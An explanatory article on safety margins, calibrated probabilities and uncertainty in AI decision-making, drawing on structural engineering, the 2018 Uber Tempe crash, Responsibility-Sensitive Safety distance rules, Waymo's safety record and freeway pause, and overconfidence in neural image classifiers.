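# Safety Margins and Uncertainty Estimates in AI Decisions

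## Safety margins, calibrated probabilities and the decisions built on them

An AI system that steers a car, reads a mammogram or answers a question acts on predictions, some of which are wrong. Its designers have two broad ways to keep these errors from doing harm. They can have the system estimate how likely it is to be wrong and use that estimate to decide whether to go ahead, slow down or hand over to a person. They can also leave a safety margin between the system's actions and the point at which harm begins, wide enough to absorb errors that nobody estimated. Many systems combine the two. Engineers argued over the merits of probabilities and safety margins long before cars used neural networks, and much of the vocabulary comes from engineering.

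### Factors and margins

A safety factor is multiplicative. It is the ratio of the load a design can bear to the load its designers expect, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest expected load. A safety margin is additive, a fixed amount between the planned action and the limit, such as the minimum distance that keeps two aircraft apart. If the expected load doubles, a factor of 2 doubles the reserve too, while a margin of ten tonnes stays the same.

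Builders have presumably always added extra strength, but in *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) dates the use of numerical safety factors to the second half of the 19th century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from W. J. M. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* of 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

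Safety factors have never been uniform. Under *Strength and deformation* (2010) in the US Code of Federal Regulations, aircraft designers normally multiply the prescribed limit load by 1.5. For earthworks and foundations, *Design of Geostructural Systems* (Vardanega and Bolton, 2015) reproduces the classical values from a 1948 textbook by Terzaghi and Peck. An embankment gets 1.5, or only 1.1 to 1.2 if engineers monitor it. A single pile gets 2.5 to 3 if someone has tested it under load, and 6 if the designer relied on a standard formula instead. The pile values show why some engineers call the safety factor a "factor of ignorance", since it is larger when less has been checked.

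The reserve in a safety margin is meant to cover five sources of failure, which Hansson takes from the standard accounts of structural mechanics: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, such as a design mistake. Engineers can measure loads and test steel, so they can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions. The other three are faults in the calculation that would have to produce the probability, and it is hard to see how a calculation could include the chance that it is itself wrong.

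Even for loads and materials, probability estimates are unreliable where they matter most. Hansson notes that test data on a material often fit two different distributions, such as a gamma and a lognormal, equally well. The two give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary specimens but can differ enormously for the very weak ones, which are the ones that break.

### Designing by probability or by fixed reserve

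Many engineers have rightly found fixed safety factors crude. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, Freudenthal (1962) pointed out that strength and load both vary, so a single safety factor shows only where the distribution of their quotient lies. A structure fails when that quotient falls below 1, so the frequency of such cases matters most. Suppose two structures each have an average strength of 200 and an average load of 100, giving both a factor of 2, and that strength and load vary independently with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. With standard deviations of 20 for strength and 10 for load, a structure fails about 4 times in a million; with 50 and 30, it fails about 4 times in a hundred. Freudenthal concluded that the probability of failure should replace the conventional factor, or at least be treated as the only rational measure of it.

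Ditlevsen (1997), in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, showed the same unevenness in a building code then in force. The code used partial factors, which are separate factors for separate loads and strengths, and the structures it allowed differed considerably in reliability. Ditlevsen saw an urgent need for a standard probabilistic code, but also showed how much such a code depends on convention. If one assumes that designs at the target reliability are optimal, one can calculate the cost of failure that would make them so. Two probabilistic formats that are by and large equally justifiable can give costs that differ by several orders of magnitude.

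Hansson's case against relying on probabilities alone starts from the distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Hansson argues that nearly all real decisions are made under uncertainty, including those that analysts treat as risk for simplicity. In one example, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life saved, money that could save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and an error could be disastrous.

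A defender of probability can answer this by including the chance of a mistaken analysis in the analysis itself. If there is one chance in a hundred that the calculation is badly wrong, and a ship with a wrong calculation sinks once in a thousand voyages, the true risk is at least one in 100,000 per voyage, whatever the original figure was, and the lifeboats may well be worth their cost. This reasoning is valid, but the result now depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which no test series produced. Vardanega and Bolton recount a related objection that Bolton raised in 1981. Statistical methods assume that the model is right, just as a coin-tossing trial assumes a fair penny, so they cannot measure how wrong the model is.

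Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, treat probabilistic design and safety factors as complementary. Probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability. Because probability cannot determine how large a reserve against such dangers should be, engineers have mostly relied on experience. Vardanega and Bolton cite Meyerhof's observation that code writers tuned the minimum values in partial-factor codes to reproduce the traditional safety factors.

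In August 2024 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued a rule that uses both approaches. It covers aircraft whose control systems affect the loads on the structure. When such a system fails, the structure must withstand the resulting loads multiplied by a factor that depends on how probable the failure is. At the moment of failure, the factor is 1.5 for the more probable failures and falls to 1.25 as the probability drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For the rest of the flight, it falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as the probability of being in the failed state falls. This part of the rule is probabilistic design. Designers may also leave a failure out of the assessment if it is "extremely improbable", but they must assume that failures with a single cause occur, whatever their calculated probability. Airbus and Bombardier, among others, asked for an exemption for single failures that a manufacturer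 had shown to be extremely improbable, and the FAA refused.

### Reserves and safe failure in machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies this way of thinking to systems that learn from data. It defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful events, and takes four families of safety measures from the engineering literature. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) had sorted 24 principles into these families: inherently safe design (such as filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen), safety reserves, safe failure, and procedural safeguards such as audits and warnings.

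Varshney traces the difficulty to how machine learning models are trained, which is usually by selecting the model with the lowest average error over a set of examples. If L measures the error on one example and h is the model, training minimises (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the m examples. That average accounts for risk in Hansson's sense but not for uncertainty. The examples may come from different conditions than those in which the model is used. Some regions of possible inputs may have no examples, and there the model's output depends on built-in assumptions rather than evidence. A low average error also offers little assurance when a hospital uses the model on a handful of patients, whereas a web portal choosing headlines can average over billions of clicks.

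Varshney defines a safety reserve by the worst case over the unknown conditions. Let θ be those conditions, R(h, θ) the expected error of model h under them, and B(θ) the error of the best model one could have chosen knowing θ. The designer keeps small either the largest ratio R(h, θ) / B(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor, or the largest difference R(h, θ) − B(θ), which corresponds to a margin. These two criteria can favor different models. Suppose the best possible error is 2% in one hospital and 10% in another. Model A has errors of 2% and 16%, and model B has errors of 4% and 12%. A is better by the ratio, since its worst error is 1.6 times the best possible, compared with 2 times for B. B is better by the difference, since it is 2 percentage points above the best possible error in both hospitals, while A is 6 points above it in the second.

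The analogy is imperfect, because a steel beam with a safety factor of 2 has spare strength even against causes nobody thought of, while the worst case over θ covers only the conditions the designer listed.

The other family is safe failure, which leaves a system harmless when something goes wrong, as a fuse or a dead man's handle on a train does. The machine-learning counterpart is the reject option. When the model cannot give a reliable prediction, it gives none (abstention), and usually a person takes over the case (deferral). A system's fallback action is what it does when it is too uncertain to proceed, which may also be stopping or returning to a known safe setting. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) note in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that handing a case to a person suits decisions that can wait, but that only an automatic stop like the dead man's handle, carried out in a reasonable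 manner, works on a scale of milliseconds.

A reject option also needs a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful. Designers commonly choose cases near the classifier's decision boundary, which divides possible inputs into classes such as healthy and diseased. This works where examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the two classes overlap. Where there are few or no examples, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, so distance from it means little and an unusual case can look certain just because it lies far away. Varshney recommends always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

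### What a stated probability means

People who act on a model's probabilities need them to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events happen. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains this with a system that examines eye scans. Of the scans to which the system gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show disease. Calibration matters even when the most likely answer stays the same. A doctor will probably do nothing about a 0.1% chance of disease but order more tests at 30%, although "healthy" is the better guess in both cases.

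The usual summary of how far a model departs from this ideal is the expected calibration error:

ECE = E[ |p − E[y | p]| ]

Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and E[y | p] is the frequency of the event among the cases given probability p. In practice an evaluator sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions are 1% and the event happens in 1% of those cases, while the other 100 are 80% and it happens in 60%. The error is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which looks small even though a tenth of the predictions are too high by 20 percentage points.

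The measure also gives an error of zero to a model that assigns every patient the overall frequency of the disease, even though such a model doesn't help a doctor tell patients apart. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes the measure as discontinuous and sensitive to small changes in the predictions. For example, if a model predicts 50% for every case and the event happens in half of them, the error is 0. If each prediction then shifts by a tenth of a percentage point, up where the event happens and down where it does not, the event happens in every case at 50.1% and in none at 49.9%, and the error jumps to about 0.5.

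Calibration concerns the total uncertainty in a prediction, which researchers commonly divide into two parts that call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the data. More data of the same kind will not remove it, but a better sensor or more careful labelling may help, within limits such as a car camera's inability to see round a corner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends estimating the epistemic part with Bayesian methods or with an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

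The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured, so much of the uncertainty looks like noise. Measuring a second feature separates the classes, but the larger space has more empty regions where the model has seen no data. Aleatoric uncertainty has fallen and epistemic uncertainty has risen, though the world has not changed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine learning needs more than two concepts, and that researchers confuse different quantities when they use the two terms for all of them. The terms are still useful as a rough guide to whether more data would help.

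All of this assumes that the model is used on data similar to the data its developers tested it on. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. The National Academies list three causes. The training data may omit conditions that do occur, they may come from a simulator that differs from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts a model trained at a university hospital. Rudner and Toner give the example of a car trained in San Francisco and then driven in snow in Boston. They stress that a model calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data, and later experiments on image classifiers support this.

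### When to brake

Whether a car should brake depends on the probability of a collision and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that braking needlessly causes a loss of 1, in discomfort and delay, and that a collision causes a loss of 1,000. Let p be the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake, and assume that braking prevents it. The expected loss is 1,000p from driving on and 1 − p from braking, since braking causes a loss only when it was needless. Braking is therefore better when 1,000p exceeds 1 − p, which means when p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when there is a 99.9% chance that no collision would have happened. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss.

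Suppose the model reports a 0.05% chance of collision in situations where collisions actually occur 1% of the time. Based on this estimate, the expected loss is 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so the car drives on. The actual average loss from driving on is 10, about ten times the loss from braking.

The gap between 0.05% and 1% is 0.95 percentage points. If every prediction were off by that much, the expected calibration error would be 0.0095, which many developers would consider a good result. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that this error limits the loss from trusting a model as long as the stakes are bounded, but the limit rises with the stakes. With costs of this size, the limit is about 9.5 per situation, and the car's actual loss, compared with braking, is 9.

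Calibration error can also overstate the harm. If the model reports a 20% risk when the true risk is 40%, it is off by 20 points, but nothing is lost because the car brakes either way. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, start from a similar case, with a calibration error of 0.2 and no loss. They propose measuring miscalibration by the largest loss it could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This suits a forecaster who does not know how people will use the numbers. The car's designer knows which decision depends on them, and needs good calibration around 0.1% far more than anywhere else. Calibration is hard to check in that range. In 10,000 situations, one expects 5 collisions if the true risk is 0.05% and 10 if it is 0.1%, and chance alone can easily make the two risks hard to tell apart.

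### How large a reserve

A designer who distrusts such small probabilities may prefer to keep a safety margin, but the size of that margin usually depends on an assumption about probabilities. Suppose a car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the designer wants a margin that the measurement error will exceed only once in a thousand times. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, a margin of 3.09 standard deviations is enough. If they have the same variance but follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, they exceed that margin about 0.64% of the time, more than six times as often as planned.

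A designer might not notice the heavy tail. A common check is whether about 95% of errors fall within two standard deviations, and both curves pass it (95.4% for the Gaussian, 95.9% for the t distribution). Errors beyond the reserve are too rare to reveal the difference reliably. In 200 measurements, the expected number is 0.2 for the Gaussian and 1.3 for the t distribution, which will produce none more than a quarter of the time. A careful statistician could still tell these particular curves apart by their centres, since the t distribution puts 82% of errors within one standard deviation and the Gaussian 68%. But errors can look Gaussian near the centre and still have a heavy tail. If one measurement in 200 comes from a sensor fault with enormous errors and the rest are Gaussian, a test of 100 measurements will miss the fault about 61% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without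 a failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that a reserve fails no more than once in a thousand uses.

Engineers do something close to this where they can afford such testing. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Material strength properties and material design values* requires aircraft designers to use a strength that the material will reach with 99% probability, at 95% confidence, if the failure of a single part could cause the component to fail. For redundant structures, where other parts can take over the load, 90% probability is enough. A designer who assumes nothing about the shape of the strength distribution can meet the 99% standard by testing 299 specimens and using the strength of the weakest, or the 90% standard by doing the same with 29. With fewer specimens, the designer has to assume a shape for the distribution.

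This is an instance of a lower confidence bound, which in its general form is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty:

lower bound = μ − kσ

A cautious system can rank its options by the lower bound μ − kσ, where μ is the estimate, σ is its standard deviation, and k sets the degree of caution. This gives up some expected performance for protection against error. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and action B has an estimated value of 8 with a standard deviation of 1. A has the higher estimate, but with k = 2 the bounds are 2 and 6, so the system picks B. For a quantity that is dangerous when high, such as the speed of an oncoming car, the system adds kσ instead.

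The weak point for a learned model is σ. In a strength test, σ can be measured on specimens from the same production as the parts that will fly, but a learned model's σ comes from the model itself or from an ensemble of similar models. Rudner and Toner warn that all members of an ensemble may give the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar input. σ is then small, and even a large k adds little margin. This is a reason to keep some reserve that does not depend on the model's own estimate. The National Academies describe a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should approach slowly to give its cameras a better view, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is of a kind the system has never encountered and looks able to move, the car should keep a very large distance from it.

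## Automated driving: the Tempe crash and rules for keeping a safe distance

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

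### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that class usually go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane.

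Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

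| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
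| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was crossing from the left, towards the car's lane. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown this movement, and usually went back to treating her as stationary. When it kept a classification even briefly, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. Because of these predictions, the software did not treat her as an obstacle until 1.5 seconds before impact.

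By then she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

The car still didn't brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h).

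### Unused doubt and missing margins

The repeated reclassification was a sign of epistemic uncertainty, much like disagreement within an ensemble, but the software did not respond with more caution. If anything, the uncertainty made it less cautious, because it treated an object it could not identify as stationary. The object's positions over several seconds would have shown that it was crossing the road, whatever it was. A needless slowdown is so much less harmful than a death that even a small chance of the object entering the lane would have justified slowing down early.

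Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, though Uber's engineers knew by then which case the software had to handle.

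Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake. Its deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or increase faster than 5 m/s³, so reaching maximum braking took 1.4 seconds. If the car could not avoid a collision within these limits, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The police found that the car could have decelerated at about 9 m/s² on that road. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software registered the emergency. Had it immediately braked at 9 m/s², it would have stopped in about 21 metres. If the brakes had needed 0.2 seconds to take effect, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.

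The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It braked only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing the car slightly gave the pedestrian time to get clear.

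That left the operator as the main safeguard. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the software gave no alert when the one-second delay began. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by a personal phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing causes.

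When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and dropped the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But the cars now drove no faster than 25 mph, so that result doesn't show that Uber could have dropped the delay at 45 mph.

### A minimum distance by formula

Uber's software braked only if it predicted that an object would get in the way. A designer can instead work out the worst that another road user might reasonably do and have the car keep enough distance to cope with it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed rules for doing this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

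The simplest rule concerns one car following another. Suppose the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. It stops after v_f² / 2b_f. The rear car, travelling at v_r, needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time. It covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_r or harder, and needs at most (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r to stop. The gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

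d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_r is smaller than b_f in the formula. Once the two cars are at the same speed, the front car slows faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

For example, if two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². In the worst case, it covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, so the gap must be about 43 metres. This is 2.2 seconds of driving at 20 m/s, close to the two-second rule that many learner drivers are taught. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², its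 braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the required gap to about 24 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car doing this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that no collisions occur.

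This distance depends on the four assumed numbers, not on a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, as a margin of k standard deviations does. Suppose the rear car keeps the 24-metre gap because its designer assumed it would brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it brakes at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the rear car hits it at about 45 km/h.

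### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. The values could differ between human and robotic drivers, since a computer usually responds faster, and between dry and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that RSS as a whole draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that where the line falls depends on what a particular society accepts. If manufacturers set the values themselves, they would have a commercial reason to choose shorter distances, since other drivers will cut in less often on a car that leaves 24 metres than on one that leaves 43.

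One objection to preparing cars for the worst is that they will obstruct traffic, and the effect can be large. If all cars are 5 metres long and drive at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 2,500 cars an hour with gaps of 24 metres and about 1,500 with gaps of 43 metres. If each car had to allow for the one in front stopping instantly, the gap would be 68 metres and the lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour.

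Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that excessive conservatism would block traffic and confuse human drivers, and they made a useful driving style one of the three goals of RSS. They reply that a car need only allow for reasonable behavior by others. Human drivers do the same, since nobody could drive while guarding against everything physically possible. I think this answers the objection, but it also limits the guarantee, because the proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than b_f. Regulators would have to decide how often they will tolerate that.

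The rule also depends on accurate measurements of the position and speed of whatever is ahead. It would have helped little in Tempe while the software treated the pedestrian as a stationary object beside the lane. Mobileye's proposal deals with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. How much protection this gives depends on how often each subsystem fails and whether they fail together, so estimating it still requires probabilities.

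### A detector in clear weather and in fog

Developers often describe a detector's reliability with a single figure for all the test data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate it separately for each driving situation, such as clear weather by day or fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector has found r people in a situation and missed s, the estimated chance of finding the next one is

E = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

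where a is an initial guess, normally 0.5, that counts as much as two observations. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and falls as data accumulate.

They tested a detector from the widely used YOLO family on a large set of American street images. It found 65.3% of the 24,650 people in the test images. A car sees the same person in many successive images, so it would be less likely to miss someone altogether than this figure suggests. For the 4,242 people in clear daytime conditions, the estimated detection rate was 65.0%, with an uncertainty of 0.0005. Only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector found 5 of them, which gave an estimate of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083.

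The misses in fog barely affect the overall figure because fewer than one person in a thousand appeared in those foggy scenes. Even if the detector had missed all 22, it would still have found 65.3% of people overall. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 detections out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, so the detector is very likely worse in fog, but these data don't show how much worse. The evidence may be even weaker, since several of the 22 people could have been in the same image. Herd and colleagues conclude that a developer should either keep the system out of such conditions or test it there first.

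The method depends on each observation being labelled with the correct situation. Herd and colleagues found that mislabelled data can noticeably distort the estimate for a rare situation. Under their formula, wrongly labelling just 1% of the clear-day observations as foggy dawn would make the foggy-dawn estimate less accurate, raising it from 25% to about 51%, while lowering its stated uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

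Someone also has to list the situations in advance. The Tempe crash happened on a dry, lit road, and a list based on weather and time of day would not have singled out a person wheeling a bicycle across the road. A longer list helps only up to a point, because each new distinction leaves less data for each situation. In the test images, a truck in fog at night appeared once, and the detector missed it. For that situation, the method gives an estimate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the estimate depends mostly on the initial guess.

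### Waymo's record and its freeway pause

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has far more data than Uber had in 2018. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Seven of the injury crashes involved pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

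These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can check it. The human figures are less certain, because Waymo has to correct for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police and cannot adjust for the time of day, but only a very large error could account for a reduction of this size.

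The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These include cases where another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind, which the Waymo car can do little to prevent by keeping its distance from the car in front. Uber's test cars were also hit from behind in 25 of their 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe.

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that counting miles was a poor way to establish safety. They calculated that a company would need to drive 30 million miles to show that its cars cause no more fatal accidents than human drivers, and 30 billion to show that they are a thousand times safer, and would have to start again after every software change. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, nine times the smaller distance, and injury crashes are frequent enough to compare without waiting for deaths. Their argument is stronger for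 unusual situations. Suppose Waymo's cars have ten times the human rate of injury crashes on some kind of road layout that makes up one mile in 10,000. In 271 million miles this would cause about one injury crash, which nobody would notice among 180. The record shows that unusual situations on city streets have not caused many injuries in total, but a car could still be dangerous in one of them.

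The record is even less informative about freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these places as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

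Any developer can anticipate construction zones, and repeated failures in them suggest a systematic weakness rather than bad luck. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many construction zones the cars handled correctly. The failures also don't show whether the software's uncertainty estimate was high when the cars drove in. If it was, Waymo could have the cars slow down or stop whenever the estimate is high. If it was low, such a rule would not have helped, and the cars would need a restriction that applies regardless of the estimate, as the ban does. Waymo's cars can still use city streets, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will continue testing with trained specialists on board.

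## Image classifiers: why a neural network's confidence fails on unfamiliar data

A rule such as "slow down when unsure" protects people only if the software's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Each answer is easy to check, and a tester can make the pictures gradually stranger. The best-known experiments, from 2017 to 2021, used networks that are now old. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have overturned some findings and confirmed others.

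### From scores to probabilities

A classifier first computes a score for each class, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If the scores are z₁ to z_K, class k gets the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all K classes. Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an image a score of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 0 for vehicle. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The highest of these, 86.7%, is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

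Softmax makes the numbers look like probabilities whether or not they match how often the classifier is right. Whether they match depends on training, which usually minimises the log loss, the average of −ln p over the training images, where p is the probability given to the correct class. In theory this should produce good probabilities, because with unlimited data the true ones give the lowest loss. But a large network can learn to classify almost every training image correctly, and it can then reduce the loss further by enlarging its scores. If the image above does show a pedestrian, doubling the scores to 8, 4 and 0 raises the confidence to 98.2% and cuts the loss from 0.143 to 0.018 without changing the answer. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its scores are still large. If the image actually shows a bicycle, the doubling raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0.

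*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network that became overconfident while training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while the share of images it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who wants the most accurate network would therefore choose an overconfident one.

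Guo and colleagues trained another 110-layer network on the same photographs by a slightly different method. Its expected calibration error was 0.165, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. A five-layer network of a 1990s design was much less accurate, but its calibration error was only 0.049. Deeper and wider networks were generally worse calibrated, as were networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers did not claim to have proved that these features cause overconfidence.

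### Temperature scaling

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0:

| Class | Score | Probability before | Score divided by 2 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Bicycle | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Vehicle | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The order of the classes never changes, so the classifier is as accurate as before. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images held back from training, which takes a fraction of a second. This cut calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013 for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Corrections with many adjustable numbers usually did no better.

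A single number can correct so much that the network's confidence seems to have been too high in a fairly uniform way. But the developer chooses T using familiar images, and Guo and colleagues assumed that later images would come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling also depends only on the scores. If a shopping trolley happens to get scores of 4, 2 and 0, the corrected classifier gives 66.5% confidence that it is a pedestrian, the same as for a blurry picture of a person with those scores.

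### No place for "none of the above"

The trolley belongs to none of the three classes, yet its probabilities must still sum to 1. Rudner and Toner give the example of a zip code reader that scans a page with a bug splattered across it and has to divide its probability among the ten digits. The most cautious output is 10% for each digit, but ordinary training on digits doesn't teach the network to respond that way. Adding an eleventh class for everything else would require examples representing everything else, and nobody has such a collection.

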